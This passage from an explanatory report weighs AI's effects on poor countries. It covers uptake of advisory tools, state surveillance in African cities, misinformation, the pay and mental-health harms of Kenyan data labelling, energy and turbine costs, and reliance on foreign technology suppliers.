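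Governments can also improve the balance by helping more people use the tools. In the example with logarithmic utility, raising the share of households that use the adviser from 10% to 15% turns a net loss into a net gain. Rethink Priorities recommends that funders pay for staff and infrastructure alongside the software. Some evidence from Kenya supports this. Clinicians at Penda Health made clearly fewer mistakes with AI only after managers had coached them to use it.

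### Surveillance and false information

Some harms from AI fall on people whose jobs are safe. Even if these harms are small for each person, they can change the result when they affect many people. With logarithmic utility, the first case in the example has a net gain of about 41,900. If the country has three million households living on $600 a year, a harm equivalent to each household losing $8 a year would cancel that gain. Rethink Priorities argues that damage to institutions and trade could outweigh AI's benefits for health and farming, but it does not estimate the size of that damage.

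Surveillance reaches nearly everybody in a city. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026) describes research by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, on 11 African countries, from low-income Rwanda to Mauritius. Their governments have spent at least $2 billion on cameras and software that recognise faces and number plates, bought mostly from Chinese companies. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Nigeria alone spent more than $470 million.

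In Mozambique, the authorities put surveillance cameras in places where the political opposition is strong. Research found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the countries studied. A study cited by the World Bank found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more of this technology after unrest, and that it then suppressed further unrest. A government that can prevent protests cheaply has less need to win support by running good schools and clinics, so surveillance could also weaken the services that AI is supposed to improve.

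Citizens can also use AI to watch the government. The non-governmental organisation Transparency International Ukraine runs DOZORRO, a project that uses machine learning to flag suspicious government contracts. The World Bank credits the project with helping to save billions of dollars since 2017. But Ukraine publishes its contracts and has an active civil society. The same software would achieve little in a country where contracts are secret or officials can ignore complaints.

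False information has done grave harm in at least one poor country. In Myanmar, Facebook's algorithms, which chose the posts people saw, helped spread hate speech against Rohingya Muslims. This contributed to what United Nations investigators described as potential genocide. Generative AI now makes fake text, pictures and video cheap to produce, and at least 16 countries had used it to influence public debate by 2023, according to the World Bank. Africa has 66 active fact-checking organisations, or one for every 23 million people, compared with one for every 5 million in Europe.

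In a South African study, people who received fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months became better at recognising new false claims, particularly if they were paid to read the fact-checks. AI might make such a service cheaper or let people report corruption in their own language, but the World Bank doubts whether these uses can keep up with the harmful ones.

### Low pay for data work in Kenya

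AI companies need people to label examples for their models and to filter out disturbing material. A 2023 investigation cited by the World Bank found that some Kenyan data labellers earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. In a lawsuit that year, Kenyan content moderators reported diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety.

Labelling provides paid work for people who may have few other options. A labeller who would earn less without AI has gained income, even if the pay is low, but her psychological injury has to be weighed against that gain. The World Bank argues that a few large buyers hold wages below what the work is worth. If so, higher pay and proper counselling would improve the balance without ending the work. But companies can move the work to another country fairly cheaply, which makes it hard for Kenya to insist on these improvements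 on its own.

### Energy prices

AI's data centres use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand, up from 485 in 2025 (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Little of this demand is in the poorest countries. BNP Paribas' *The energy factor* puts the AI sector's share of electricity demand at less than 0.5% outside the United States, Europe and Asia.

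Poor countries could still pay more because they buy equipment on the same world market. *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says* (Marshall, 2026) describes a forecast that gas turbines will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price. At the forecast price, the turbines for a 100-megawatt power station would cost about $60 million instead of $20 million. The data-centre boom is worsening a turbine shortage but is not its only cause. In Viet Nam, only one project has secured a turbine, and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, expects the country to miss its 2030 target for gas power.

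Higher electricity bills in 2026 are poor evidence of harm from AI. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused that year's jump in gas prices, which pushed up wholesale electricity prices.

A local data centre could raise or lower other people's bills. Households may have to make up the difference if a utility sells it power at a discount, but a data centre that pays the full cost can help an indebted utility stay solvent. Ethiopia's government hopes that data centres will improve its utility's finances and bring in foreign currency, but the Energy for Growth Hub argues that the outcome depends on planning and open contracts. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* estimates that AI could also cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage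 points. A low-income country with few such industries would save little.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country that depends on one foreign supplier can lose most of a tool's benefit to a price rise, as the shopkeeper could with her advertising software. If the farmers' adviser began to cost $26 a year, households would keep only $4 of their $30 gain, and the clerks' losses would exceed the households' remaining gains even with logarithmic utility.

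Surveillance systems are a documented case of dependence on foreign technology. ADF Magazine, a United States military publication for African readers, quotes the Institute of Development Studies' finding that loans for these systems are "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services". Guinea signed a $56 million agreement in March 2026. Civilian tools carry a similar risk, because more than 90% of the computing capacity for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, according to Rethink Priorities.

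Foreign suppliers also give poor countries access to technology they could not afford to develop. The World Bank warns that building everything at home would take money from health and education, and that even a local data centre usually needs foreign chips and software. It recommends open models, several suppliers and small contracts that a government can move to another company. India's public payments system suggests that an open alternative can work on a large scale. Any private company can build on it, and it handled about 70% of the country's digital payments in the 2023–24 financial year. A small low-income country would find it much harder to build such a system alone, but it could negotiate prices and terms jointly with its neighbours.
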